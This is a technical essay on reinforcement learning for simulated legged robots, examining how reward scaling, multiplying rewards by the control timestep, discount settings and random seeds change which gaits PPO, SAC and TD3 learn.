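The code also adapts the learning rate, aiming for a KL divergence of 0.01, which measures how far the policy's distribution of actions has moved. It divides the learning rate by 1.5 if the divergence exceeds 0.02 and multiplies it by 1.5 if the divergence is below 0.005. If a large c makes the policy's steps too small, the learning rate rises until they return to their normal size. The critic uses the same learning rate, so its steps grow too.

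Other implementations separate the policy and critic networks. ProtoMotions, Nvidia's framework for simulated humanoids, gives each its own optimiser. The current RSL-RL builds them as separate models but has a single limit of 1.0 for both, according to its *Algorithms* page. Applying that limit to each model separately would remove the coupling in the table, so the effect of c can depend on the version of the library.

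PPO has another constant in reward units, which neither Adam nor the adaptive learning rate can offset. RSL-RL discourages the critic from moving an estimate more than 0.2 from its value when the robot collected the data. For each sample, the code computes the error of the critic's new estimate and the error of a copy held within 0.2 of the old estimate, then uses the larger. Once the new estimate has moved more than 0.2 towards the target, the copy has the larger error. The copy no longer responds to the network's parameters, so the critic learns nothing more from that sample until the next batch of data.

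How much this limit matters depends on the size of the returns. Suppose a robot's reward terms add up to 3. If the code multiplies rewards by the control step of 0.02 s, the robot earns 0.06 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its return approaches 0.06/0.01 = 6. Without the multiplication, it earns 3 per step and its return approaches 300. A critic that starts at zero and moves 0.2 per iteration reaches 6 in 30 iterations and 300 in 1,500, which is as long as Rudin and colleagues' whole training run. Real critics move faster, because one gradient step can overshoot the limit and learning about some states also shifts the estimates for others. Even so, the critic is likely to lag much further behind without the multiplication.

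Other PPO libraries include warnings about this. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, a note marked "IMPORTANT" states that the limit depends on the reward scaling, and the limit is off by default. The corresponding comment in Ray's reinforcement learning library advises raising the limit if the expected values are large. RSL-RL leaves the limit on, and its value of 0.2 comes from the same setting that limits changes in the policy's action probabilities.

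### Soft Actor-Critic and the price of randomness

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which dates from 2018, keeps past experience in a replay buffer and, unlike PPO, reuses it many times. It also maximises something different. At each step it adds the entropy H of the policy, a measure of how random the actions are, multiplied by a temperature α. Scaling the reward by c gives

Σ (c r + α H) = c Σ (r + (α/c) H)

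so it has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c. Here the optimum does move, because c multiplies the reward and leaves the entropy term alone.

For example, doubling the random noise on each of a quadruped's twelve joints adds 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3, to the entropy. At α = 0.01, this adds 0.083 per step to SAC's objective. If the extra noise reduces the reward by 0.05 per step through worse tracking and higher penalties, SAC favours the noisier policy. If all the reward weights are ten times larger, the noise reduces the reward by 0.5 while the entropy bonus stays at 0.083, so SAC favours the quieter policy. If the weights are ten times smaller, SAC would favour much more noise. With a fixed temperature, a reward scale that is too small therefore keeps the robot moving at random, and one that is too large may stop it exploring after it finds its first workable gait.

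Later implementations usually tune the temperature α during training. Sabatini and colleagues raise α when the policy's entropy is below a target and lower it when the entropy is above. SAC then maximises reward subject to a minimum amount of randomness. If the rewards are c times larger, α settles at c times its old value and the final policy is the same. The designer chooses a target entropy instead of a temperature, and the target doesn't depend on the units of the reward. It may still depend on the robot. Sabatini and colleagues used a target scale of 0.167 for their quadrupeds and 0.5 for the G1 and H1 humanoids.

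Their settings allow a rough estimate of how long the tuning takes. The temperature α starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.00002, and each of the 800 iterations contains 200 gradient steps. If the optimiser is Adam, ln α changes by at most about 0.00002 per step, so α can change by a factor of about 25 over the whole run. If the starting temperature suits the original reward and someone multiplies all the weights by ten, the temperature needs about 575 iterations to rise tenfold to match. Until then, the robot explores less than the designer intended, while its gait is taking shape.

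Sabatini and colleagues bound SAC's actions, not its rewards or returns, and don't vary the overall reward scale. SAC spreads its early actions over the range the simulator declares. If that range is far wider than walking needs, the robot moves erratically from the first iteration, and if it is too narrow, the joints barely move. Sabatini and colleagues compute the range from each joint's limits and start with a noise level of 0.15, compared with RSL-RL's default of 1.0 for PPO. This keeps the robot's first movements close to its standing pose, which made learning faster and more stable. It also means that SAC and PPO start learning from different movements, even with the same reward.

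### Critics with a fixed range

In some newer algorithms, the reward scale has a more abrupt effect. In TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), the critic estimates the return from each action in a given state, and the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. TD3 has no entropy term, so c does not change a balance between reward and entropy. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapted the algorithm to massively parallel simulation, with batches of 32,768 samples and a distributional critic. Such a critic predicts a probability for each of a set of possible returns, evenly spaced between a lowest value v_min and a highest value v_max, instead of a single number.

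Returns outside that range end up at its edge. If the range is −10 to 10, the robot above, with its return of 6, fits within it. Without the multiplication by the control step, its return is 300, but the critic's estimate can't exceed 10. Similarly, two gaits that earn 0.83 and 0.78 per step have returns of 83 and 78, and the critic values both at 10. Because the estimate doesn't change from one action to the next, the policy has no direction in which to improve. If the designer multiplies every weight by 0.02, the returns become 1.66 and 1.56, and the critic can assign the two gaits different values.

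Setting a very wide range to be safe also makes it harder for the critic to distinguish gaits with similar returns. With 101 possible returns, the spacing between them is 0.2 for a range from −10 to 10 and 6 for a range from −300 to 300. The critic can still represent an average between two neighbouring values by splitting the probability between them, but a five-point difference between gaits then appears only as small shifts in those probabilities.

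Seo and colleagues found that the distributional critic helped in most cases. They say v_min and v_max are not particularly hard to tune, and they publish tuned values with their code. They also suggest normalising the rewards, as the SimbaV2 algorithm does, which would reduce the need to match the range between v_min and v_max to each task. Dividing the reward by its typical size at each speed, as Liang and colleagues did, would help for the same reason. Sabatini and colleagues avoided distributional critics because they add complexity and can add variance to policy updates. They trained two ordinary critics and used the lower estimate.

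### One reward, different gaits

These mechanisms all follow from the formulas and the code. The related published comparisons below show what happens to the gait when the algorithm changes but the reward stays the same.

Seo and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in MuJoCo Playground with a reward that earlier designers had tuned for PPO. The robot walked naturally when trained with PPO, but with FastTD3 it made abrupt arm movements that ruled out use on a real robot. They then strengthened the penalties until FastTD3 produced a smooth gait. When they trained PPO with the new weights, it learned slowly and the robot ended up walking too slowly to be useful.

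This comparison was made by eye from images and videos, without contact timings or joint measurements. The paper doesn't report how many runs it used for the comparison, though its other results average three runs each. The comparison can't show how often PPO would produce the jerky arms, or FastTD3 the natural walk. But the failures are large and different in kind, and they appeared in both directions, so a lucky seed is a less likely explanation than it would be for a small difference in speed error.

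Seo and colleagues suggest that designers have typically tuned existing rewards for PPO. Designers stop adjusting the weights when the gait looks right, so they never had to choose weights that rule out motions PPO doesn't find. Sabatini and colleagues trained the G1 with SAC in a different simulator, keeping PPO's reward unchanged, and found that high final rewards did not always mean natural movement. If a policy trained with SAC scored well but moved unnaturally, the reward must allow unnatural movement, and a better optimiser won't fix that.

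PPO's failure under the stronger penalties may have a different cause. PPO learns the value of a policy that acts with noise, and the action-rate penalty applies to that noise too. For independent noise with standard deviation s on each joint, the expected squared change between successive actions is 2s² per joint. Sabatini and colleagues' settings for the G1 have 37 joints and an action-rate weight of −0.005, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 adds a penalty of 2 × 37 × 0.005 = 0.37 per step, compared with a reward of 3.0 for perfect speed and turning. If the penalty were five times stronger, the noise alone would add 1.85. A PPO policy therefore has to reduce its noise, and with it its exploration, before walking can earn a high reward. TD3 also explores with noise, but its critic estimates the value of a policy that then acts almost without noise, so the noise has much less influence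 on which gait gets the highest estimated value. Seo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Two algorithms given the same reward function can still optimize different objectives if their discount factors differ. Sabatini and colleagues gave PPO and SAC identical reward functions but used a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for SAC. A reward one second away therefore counts for 0.22 of its undiscounted value in SAC, about a third of its weight in PPO. This means the two algorithms can rank gaits differently, for example if one gait accelerates quickly but falls more often. With these settings, SAC matched PPO's reward on five types of quadruped and exceeded it on the two humanoids, but SAC also varied more between random seeds.

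In another comparison, PPO clearly found a worse solution. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated human sprinter with 136 muscles. The sprinter isn't a robot, but the learning problem is similar, and the reward is unusually simple: forward speed, a fixed bonus for not falling, and a penalty for straining the joints past their limits. Policies trained with TD3 (in its FastTD3 form) and SAC ran about 100 m in ten seconds with similar gaits. PPO produced a less dynamic gait with shorter strides and covered about 60 m, despite training three to four times as long (36 to 48 hours against about 12).

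Speed dominates this reward, so distance is a fair proxy for how well each algorithm did at its task, and PPO did much worse. To test reliability, Wang and colleagues trained five FastTD3 policies with different seeds. The policies covered 98 to 101 m with consistent leg movements, though their arm swing varied. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this test for PPO, but the 40 m gap between the algorithms is unlikely to be due to chance unless PPO's results vary far more than FastTD3's.

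The reward scale might explain part of the gap. A sprinter running at 10 m/s earns 10 points per step from speed alone, which would add up to a return of about 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. If PPO limited changes in the critic's estimates to 0.2, as RSL-RL does, the critic would take a very long time to learn values that large. Wang and colleagues used a different PPO implementation, so this may not apply. Retraining PPO with the whole reward divided by 100 would be an easy way to test this.

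PPO earned the highest average return in the comparison with the most runs. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, trained a simulated Unitree H1 to copy 13 recorded human movements, including a walk, a run and a squat. They ran each algorithm 65 times, with five seeds per movement and the same reward and hyperparameter file throughout. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080. The robots stayed up for about equally long with all three, with episodes lasting about 900 to 925 steps. The difference in return came from the reward collected per step, which was roughly 1.7 for PPO, 1.4 for SAC and 1.2 for TD3.

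This reward specifies the pose at every moment, so it leaves much less room for choosing a gait. Finding an unexpected way to move helped TD3 and SAC in the sprint, but it helps little when the task is to match a recording. The implementations also differ, since Al-Hafez and colleagues used a compact version of the original TD3, while the sprinting study used FastTD3, which Seo and colleagues had tuned for parallel simulation. A ranking of algorithms on one reward is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another. Al-Hafez and colleagues compared the three algorithms only by return and episode length, so it isn't known whether the algorithms produced different-looking walks.

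## Multiplying rewards by the timestep, and what it leaves unchanged

Most legged-robot code multiplies every reward weight by the length of the control step, dt, so at 50 decisions a second (50 Hz) a weight of 1.5 becomes 0.03. Like any overall reward scale, this factor can't change which gait is best at a given control rate. It is meant to keep episode totals comparable when that rate changes, for example from 50 to 200 Hz. This works for speed tracking, but not for fall penalties, air-time rewards or action-rate penalties. The factor also doesn't adjust settings that count time in steps, such as the discount factor.

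### Where the code applies the factor

IsaacGymEnvs, an older collection of training tasks from Nvidia, multiplies the reward weights by the timestep, dt, once at start-up. Rofunc, a robot-learning library, contains a copy of its ANYmal task, in which a loop multiplies every weight by dt, including the weight for falling. legged_gym works the same way. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows the same loop, and Humanoid-Gym, a framework for two-legged robots, also uses it, according to the Chinese-language notes *Hunamoid Gym学习*.

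Isaac Lab's reward manager keeps the original weights and multiplies each term by its weight and by dt at every control step. This gives the same rewards as multiplying the weights by dt at start-up, but the difference matters when weights change during training. With start-up multiplication, the stored weights already include dt, so a schedule that overwrites one of them with −0.02 makes that penalty 50 times stronger than the same number in the settings file would.

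Isaac Lab also has a "direct" workflow, in which each task computes its whole reward in its own function. There the programmer has to include the dt factor, and omitting it from one term makes that term 50 times stronger relative to the others. MuJoCo Playground's walking task for the Go1 sums the weighted terms before multiplying by dt, which prevents this mistake.

By default, mjlab multiplies rewards by the timestep. A comment in its source code advises turning this setting off for algorithms that expect unscaled rewards, such as hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever the robot did reach, or any method that already multiplies rewards by a fixed constant. At 50 Hz, turning the setting off makes every reward 50 times larger, which matters most for critics with a fixed value range and for PPO's limit on changes to the critic's estimates.

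The factor also affects how to read training logs. Several of these projects add up each term over an episode and divide by a length in seconds. If a robot tracks its speed command perfectly for a whole episode, the logged value is then the weight itself, say 1.5. With mjlab's setting off, the logged value for the same robot at 50 Hz should be 75. The IsaacGymEnvs code divides by the maximum episode length, so a robot that tracks perfectly but falls halfway through gets a logged value of 0.75, the same as one that stays up and earns half the tracking reward. The code doesn't log the fall penalty.

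### Terms paid at every step

According to the documentation of mjlab, the factor makes episode totals "invariant to simulation frequency", so a task has the same expected episode return at 50 Hz as at 200 Hz. This is true of rate terms, which pay at every step for a state of affairs such as moving at the right speed. An episode of T seconds has T/dt steps, and each pays w · r · dt, where w is the weight and r the value of the term. If r averages r̄, the total is

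(T/dt) · w · r̄ · dt = w · r̄ · T

and dt cancels. With a weight of 1 and perfect tracking, a 20-second episode yields 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 at 50 Hz and 4,000 × 0.005 = 20 at 200 Hz. Without the factor, the totals are 1,000 and 4,000. The weight of a rate term is thus a payment per second, and LeggedGym-Ex advises designers to choose weights as if a step lasted one second.

The result assumes that the sampled values represent the whole policy step, which may not be true for torque. In the IsaacGymEnvs code, the torque penalty uses the torque from the last physics step. At 50 Hz with physics steps of 0.005 s, the code computes that torque 15 ms after the policy moves the joint's target, when the joint has had some time to follow. At 200 Hz each decision has only one physics step, so the penalty uses the torque at the moment the target moves. Exploration noise shifts the targets at random at every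 decision, so the recorded torques are probably higher at 200 Hz.

### Falls and landings

A fall happens only once per episode, so its penalty is w · dt, which shrinks with the timestep. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's reward settings for the H1 humanoid, in which the fall penalty has a weight of −200 and speed tracking a weight of 1. At 50 Hz, a fall subtracts 200 × 0.02 = 4 from the total reward, as much as four seconds of perfect tracking adds. At 200 Hz it subtracts 1, equal to one second of tracking.

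Multiplying by the timestep makes these weights easy to misread. LeggedGym-Ex gives −1 to −10 as the typical range for a fall penalty, alongside tracking weights of up to 2. At 50 Hz, a weight of −10 gives a penalty of only 0.2, which equals the reward for a fifth of a second of perfect tracking at a weight of 1. Nearly all of what the robot loses by falling is then the reward it would have earned by staying up.

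A change of control rate can reverse the order of two gaits. Suppose a reckless gait earns 0.95 per step before the factor and falls once every 20 seconds, while a careful gait earns 0.85 and never falls. With a fall weight of −200:

| | Steps between falls | Fall penalty per step | Reckless gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 200 Hz | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

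The careful gait scores better at 50 Hz and the reckless one at 200 Hz, although the robot and the reward weights are the same. If we also count the later reward lost to each fall, with a discount factor of 0.99, the reckless gait's score drops to about 0.68 at 50 Hz and 0.88 at 200 Hz, but the ranking at each rate does not change.

The air-time reward behaves in the same way, because the code adds it when a foot lands. In the version with a 0.5 s threshold, a trot in which each foot lands twice a second after a 0.25 s swing scores −0.25 on each of its eight landings per second, or −2 per second in all. At a weight of 1, multiplying by the timestep reduces this to −0.04 per second at 50 Hz and −0.01 at 200 Hz. If the robot steps twice as fast, with 0.125 s swings, the penalties rise to 0.12 and 0.03. The robot therefore gains 0.08 per second at 50 Hz by taking the slower steps, but only 0.02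 at 200 Hz, while perfect tracking earns 1 per second at both rates.

The control rate also affects what counts as a landing. The air-time code in LeggedGym-Ex treats a foot as still on the ground if it touched the ground in the previous control step, so it ignores gaps of a single step, which last 20 ms at 50 Hz and 5 ms at 200 Hz. If a foot loses contact for 10 ms, the code ignores the gap at 50 Hz but records a new landing at 200 Hz. With that project's threshold of 0.3 s, the robot then gets nearly the full −0.3 penalty for a 10 ms swing.

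### Differences between successive steps

The action-rate penalty acts on an output with a smooth part, which drives the legs through their stride, and a random part, which PPO adds for exploration. The control rate affects the two parts differently.

If the smooth part of the action changes at a rate ȧ, it moves by about ȧ · dt in one step, and its contribution to the penalty is proportional to ȧ² · dt². Cutting dt from 0.02 to 0.005 s divides that contribution by 16. The random part is new at every step, so it contributes 2s² per joint whatever the value of dt, where s is the standard deviation of the noise.

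For example, suppose that each of twelve actions swings between −1 and 1 twice a second, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2:

| Sum of squared changes per step | 50 Hz | 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| From the stride | 0.38 | 0.024 |
| From the noise | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Share due to noise | 72% | 98% |

At 200 Hz the penalty restrains exploration as much as before, but it hardly restrains the movement that remains once the robot is deployed without noise. No single weight can preserve both effects. A weight 16 times larger, −0.16 instead of −0.01, would compensate for the weaker restraint on movement, but the noise of early training, with its standard deviation of about 1, would then add a penalty of 12 × 2 × 0.16 = 3.84 per step on its own. That is more than the 2.25 the Unitree quadrupeds can earn for perfect speed and turning, so code that clips negative totals to zero would give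 the robot no reward to learn from.

mjlab also offers a penalty on second differences, which targets jitter. For smooth motion this is proportional to dt⁴, so it falls about 256-fold from 50 to 200 Hz. The contribution of independent noise is 6s² per joint at either rate.

The effect of a joint acceleration weight depends on whether the code divides by the timestep, dt. IsaacGymEnvs has a term called joint acceleration, but it squares the change in joint velocity between steps without dividing by dt. Isaac Lab squares the acceleration itself, according to its *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*. The Unitree table's weight of −0.00000025 applies to true acceleration. To give the same penalty when applied to the squared change in velocity, the weight would have to be −0.000625 at 50 Hz and −0.01 at 200 Hz.

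Dividing the change in joint velocity by dt makes the penalty for smooth motion independent of the control rate, but not the penalty for impacts. When a foot strikes the ground, the joint velocity can jump by some amount Δv within a single step. If the code penalizes the raw difference, the penalty for this jump is Δv² · dt, which, as with other single-step events, is a quarter as large at 200 Hz as at 50 Hz. If the code computes acceleration over the control step, the penalty is (Δv/dt)² · dt = Δv²/dt, which is four times as large at 200 Hz as at 50 Hz.

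### The balance shifts with or without the factor

This is how the undiscounted episode total of each part changes when the control rate rises from 50 to 200 Hz and the robot moves in the same way:

| Part of the reward | With the dt factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate terms | unchanged | 4 times larger |
| Event terms | 4 times smaller | unchanged |
| Raw differences, smooth motion | 16 times smaller | 4 times smaller |
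| Raw differences, independent noise | unchanged | 4 times larger |
| Raw differences, sudden jumps | 4 times smaller | unchanged |

In each row, moving to 200 Hz multiplies the total by a number four times larger without the factor than with it, because the factor is four times smaller at 200 Hz. The ratios between the rows are the same in both columns. Falls lose weight relative to tracking at the higher rate whether or not the code multiplies by dt, so the factor alone doesn't let a designer reuse a set of weights at another control rate. LeggedGym-Ex describes the scaled rewards as "timestep-independent", which is true only of rate terms.

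Each kind of term needs its own correction to keep the balance. When rewards are multiplied by the timestep, event weights need to be four times larger at 200 Hz, so −200 becomes −800. Similarly, when Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) shortened the timestep of a simulated reaching task from 16.5 to 2 ms in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, they rescaled only some components of the reward to keep the relative weighting close to the original. They also added up the reward at every 2 ms step between decisions, so an episode included the same number of rewards at every control rate and they didn't need to multiply the total by the control step.

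Clipping negative total rewards to zero can undo part of the correction. Suppose two feet land in the same timestep after swings of 0.2 s, each landing scores −0.3 before weighting, and the tracking reward for that timestep is 1.5. At 50 Hz, with an air-time weight of 1, the total is 0.9. At 200 Hz, with the corrected weight of 4, the landing penalty is 2.4 and the total is −0.9. Clipping raises that total to zero, which removes more than a third of the penalty.

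If the designer keeps the same weights at 200 Hz, falls, quick steps and jerky actions are penalized less relative to the tracking reward. The rule for changing a single weight doesn't determine which way each term will change when several relative weights decrease together, but the robot will probably take shorter, quicker steps and move its joints more roughly.

### Settings that count steps

The invariance that mjlab describes applies to the undiscounted total reward of an episode, but the learning algorithms maximise a discounted total, in which the factor γ applies once per step. The discount horizon in seconds is roughly dt/(1 − γ), so for γ = 0.99 it is 2 s at 50 Hz and 0.5 s at 200 Hz. The trot with a period of 0.40 s would complete five strides within the longer horizon and little more than one within the shorter. A reward one second away keeps 0.61 of its value at 50 Hz but only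 0.13 at 200 Hz, so at 200 Hz a stumble that leads to a fall a second later would hardly count.

To keep the horizon fixed in seconds, γ has to change with the step:

γ_new = γ_old^(dt_new/dt_old) = 0.99^(0.005/0.02) ≈ 0.9975

Two other PPO settings are also defined in steps rather than seconds. One is λ, which controls how far ahead PPO blends δ values into an advantage. The δ value k steps ahead has a weight proportional to (γλ)^k, so the blend covers about dt/(1 − γλ) seconds. The other is the number of steps the robots take between updates.

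| Setting | 50 Hz | 200 Hz, same number | 200 Hz, same duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 (2 s) | 0.99 (0.5 s) | 0.9975 (2 s) |
| Blending parameter λ | 0.95 (0.34 s) | 0.95 (0.08 s) | 0.987 (0.33 s) |
| Steps between updates | 24 (0.48 s) | 24 (0.12 s) | 96 (0.48 s) |

With 24 steps at 50 Hz, each robot completes about one stride of a trot before each update. At 200 Hz it completes about a quarter of a stride, and PPO has to rely on the critic to estimate all later rewards. Rudin and colleagues' 1,500 updates would then cover 8.5 days of simulated walking instead of 34. Taking 96 steps restores the original simulated time but quadruples the samples per update, to about 393,000 for 4,096 robots.

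The IsaacGymEnvs code correctly handles some durations, such as the episode length and the interval between random pushes, by setting them in seconds and converting them to steps. But the discount factor and λ belong to the learning algorithm, which usually does not receive dt.

Multiplying rewards by the timestep dt also interacts with the discount factor γ. For a rate term that pays w = 1 at every step, the discounted return approaches dt/(1 − γ) with the multiplication and 1/(1 − γ) without it. If γ stays at 0.99 while dt falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the return the critic has to learn falls from 2 to 0.5 with the multiplication and stays at 100 without it. Changing only the control rate therefore makes the return less stable with the multiplication, which is meant to stabilise the reward scale. Also raising γ to 0.9975 keeps the return at 2.

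### Why short steps are harder to learn from

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, derived this pair of adjustments from the continuous-time return, an integral of reward over time. They also proved that a problem remains for algorithms such as SAC and TD3, whose critics estimate the value of individual actions. An action held for a shorter time has less influence on the return. As dt approaches zero, the value of every action approaches the value of the state, and the critic's estimates no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones.

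Suppose a robot has a return of 2, and one action loses all the reward of a single step but does no other harm. At 50 Hz that action lowers the return by 0.02, or 1 per cent. At 200 Hz it lowers the return by 0.005, or 0.25 per cent, so the critic's estimates must be four times more accurate to show the difference. Removing the dt factor doesn't help, because it multiplies the return and the loss by the same amount.

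Tallec and colleagues tested this with DDPG, the algorithm from which TD3 developed. They used two simulated walkers, Ant and Half-Cheetah, with steps from 0.05 s down to 0.002 s, and averaged five runs per setting. DDPG got worse as the steps became shorter, even though the researchers always adjusted the discount factor. Shrinking the rewards and learning rates in proportion to dt gave slightly worse results than keeping them fixed, which is fairly direct evidence that multiplying rewards by dt doesn't solve the problem. Their own method did better. It learns the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately, and divides the advantage by dt so that it doesn't vanish. Its results were quite stable on Ant, but not clearly so on Half-Cheetah.

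PPO's critic estimates only the value of states, and Tallec and colleagues left PPO out of their study. It has a different weakness. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, considered the basic form of the gradient that PPO and related algorithms estimate. They proved that in a random environment the variance of this estimate is at least

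T · c / (dt · σ²)

where T is the length of the episode, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the action noise, and c is a lower limit on how much the return still varies when the noise is known. The formula has dt in the denominator because the estimate multiplies the return by a sum of noise terms, one per step, and a sum of more independent terms varies more. Going from 50 to 200 Hz raises the limit fourfold. PPO reduces the variance by subtracting the critic's estimates and by discounting distant δ values, but when Park and colleagues measured it for untrained PPO policies, it still grew as the steps became shorter.

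Short steps also weaken exploration, because independent random actions largely cancel out. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a walker that moves left or right at 1 m/s for 2 s, picking a direction at random at each step. It earns a reward only if it ends at least 1 m from its starting point, which happens about 8 per cent of the time with 16 steps and less than 0.01 per cent with 64. On a legged robot, a random push to a joint target moves the leg much less if it lasts 5 ms than if it lasts 20 ms. With the same noise setting, a robot controlled at 200 Hz therefore tries a narrower range of movements than one at 50 Hz and is less likely to find a different gait by chance.

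Noise that is correlated from one step to the next reduces this problem. Tallec and colleagues used noise whose correlation decays at a rate of 7.5 per second. Its squared change between steps is about 3.8 times smaller at 200 Hz than at 50 Hz, so the action-rate penalty on noise would also fall, though by less than the factor of 16 that applies to smooth motion.

Park and colleagues trained PPO and a similar algorithm, TRPO, on eight simulated tasks, four of them with walking or hopping bodies. They varied the timestep, dt, from 0.05 to 0.0005 s, with eight runs per setting. Both algorithms performed worse at short timesteps, and lowering PPO's learning rate in proportion to dt did not fix this at the shortest ones. They then let the policy hold each action until the robot's state had moved a certain distance, which the policy also chose. This made performance mostly independent of dt. In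 the Swimmer task, however, their method did slightly better with longer timesteps, which they suspect helped it escape local optima. The shortest timestep is equivalent to 2,000 decisions a second, so these experiments are much better evidence about very fast control than about a move from 50 to 200 Hz.

### Which settings to adjust

On the reaching task, Farrahi and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC with control steps from 4 to 64 ms, or 250 to about 16 decisions a second, which covers the range relevant here. They did 30 runs per setting. They kept the physics step at 2 ms throughout, because changing it can alter how the simulated robot responds to the same actions. They also measured the undiscounted return, so versions with different discount factors were compared on the same measure.

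PPO's usual settings suit timesteps of about 16 ms, and with them it got almost no reward at 4 ms. A batch of 2,000 steps covers 32 s of experience at 16 ms but only 8 s at 4 ms. Scaling the batch and mini-batch sizes in proportion to 1/dt fixed this. This failure is less likely in legged-robot training, where 24 steps from 4,096 robots add up to about eight minutes of experience even at 200 Hz, although each robot contributes only 0.12 s.

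More surprisingly, keeping the durations of γ and λ fixed in seconds, as in the last column of the settings table, made PPO worse at short timesteps. Farrahi and Mahmood suggest that the gradient estimate then draws on more samples and becomes noisier, which agrees with Park and colleagues' analysis. Farrahi and Mahmood recommend lowering γ and λ for longer timesteps but leaving them unchanged for shorter ones. For a move from 50 to 200 Hz, their rule would give 96 steps between updates, make mini-batches four times larger, and keep γ and λ at 0.99 and 0.95.

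That advice preserves learning but changes the objective, since the horizon shrinks from 2 to 0.5 s. Whether this matters depends on the task. With SAC, the best discount factor at 16 ms was about 0.851 for the reaching task, a horizon of 0.1 s, and 0.9987 for balancing a double pendulum, a horizon of about 12 s. Shortening the steps with γ fixed at 0.99 greatly reduced performance on the pendulum task. Walking resembles balancing more than reaching, because a poor step can cause a fall some time later. Parallel simulation also averages over thousands of robots, which makes a noisier gradient easier to tolerate. Raising γ to about 0.9975 therefore looks like the better starting point for legged robots, though this is a judgement from two simple tasks, not a measured result.

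Farrahi and Mahmood repeated the test on a real robot arm. When they cut the control step from 40 to 10 ms and kept PPO's settings the same, the arm learned much less well in 100 minutes of practice. Increasing the batch from 400 to 1,600 steps, with γ and λ unchanged, restored its performance (five runs each). With SAC, they lengthened the step from 40 to 120 ms and did ten runs per setting. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.9227, the best value at 40 ms, helped a little. Adjusting that value to 0.786 for the longer step recovered almost all of the lost performance.

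The usual discounted return gives full weight to the first reward, although that reward arrives only at the end of the first step. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, propose starting the discount one step earlier. If every step has the same length, as is usual in simulation, this multiplies all returns by the same number, usually 0.99, and leaves the best gait unchanged. The change matters when the step length varies, as it can on a real robot. They simulated a servo motor with average steps of 40, 80 and 120 ms, random variation and an occasional delay of about a second. Over 100 runs per setting, with the learning rate tuned for each version, the corrected return never did worse than the usual one, and its advantage grew with the average step length.

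None of these four papers measured footfalls, so they don't test the prediction that unadjusted weights produce quicker and rougher steps at 200 Hz. Tallec and colleagues come closest to describing a gait when they discuss Half-Cheetah, a two-legged body that can also move on its head or its back. They suggest that these poor but workable ways of moving explain why their method's results still varied with dt on that task. If so, the control step can influence which local optimum a robot settles into, even when the algorithm adjusts its rewards, discount factor and learning rates for dt.

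## Same reward, different seed

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, can end in different gaits. Most papers that use several seeds report the average return and its spread, but few report which gait each seed produced.

### How a run commits to one gait

If two gaits earn almost the same return, as in the two-gait example, the reward has little effect on which one the algorithm learns. On a symmetric robot, two gaits can earn exactly the same return. For example, a limp with the left foot always in front uses the same torque and holds the same speed as its mirror image, so if the reward treats both sides alike, the two limps earn the same return whatever the weights.

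A PPO policy can't keep mixing two gaits for long. In each state the network outputs one average action per joint, and PPO adds bell-shaped noise around it. Suppose a trot needs an output of +0.3 for one hip and a pace needs −0.3. Averaging the two gives zero, which holds the hip at its standing angle and suits neither gait. So a small early lead for one gait tends to grow. The update makes the more successful movement more likely, so the robot practices that gait more than the other in the next batch of data.

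The noise also shrinks during training. Suppose the rival gait needs all twelve outputs to differ by 0.6 from the current ones. With the usual starting noise level of 1.0, PPO is about 0.12 times as likely to try that action as the policy's average action. At 0.2, the ratio is about 10⁻²⁴, and changing gait would take a whole sequence of such actions. From then on, the robot can only change gait gradually, through intermediate movements that may earn less than either gait.

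### Early exploration can settle the matter

In *Learning Walk and Trot from the Same Objective*, Liu, Ploeger and colleagues (2019) got two gaits from one reward by changing only how the robot explored at the start. Their simulated quadruped had eight joints and a policy with 33 parameters, four to describe each joint's repeating movement and one to set the speed of the movement. The reward was the distance travelled forward minus penalties for motor effort, ground contact and falling, with no term for the order in which the feet stepped.

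At each update the algorithm drew 50 sets of these numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, tried each for two seconds, and shifted the distribution towards the better ones. The starting spread was

Σ = σ² (I + γO)

where σ² is the variance of each number, I makes the numbers vary independently, and O is a matrix of zeros and ones that links the legs. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the link and equals the correlation between linked numbers. For a trot, O linked diagonal legs so that they tried similar movements at the same time. For a walk, each leg tried a similar movement a quarter of a stride after another.

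With γ above 0.7, the robot reliably learned the gait that matched the starting pattern, over ten trials per setting. With relative entropy policy search, one of the two algorithms tested, the pattern lasted for only the first three of 60 updates. About 150 two-second trials, or five minutes of simulated movement, were therefore enough to influence which gait emerged from a run of 3,000 trials. Runs that began with walk-like exploration ended in a walk, even though the trot was faster and the reward depends mostly on speed.

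Liu and colleagues deliberately biased exploration, and did so more strongly than a seed does by accident. Their policy also used no sensor readings, which may have made it easier to lock in a gait. In modern training, averaging over thousands of robots removes much of the accidental bias. If each of 4,096 robots were equally likely to move towards either of two gaits, the split would typically differ from half by only 0.8 percentage points. But all the robots share one initial network, so any bias from its random weights doesn't average out. This suggests that the initial weights matter relatively more in massively parallel training, although none of these experiments tested this.

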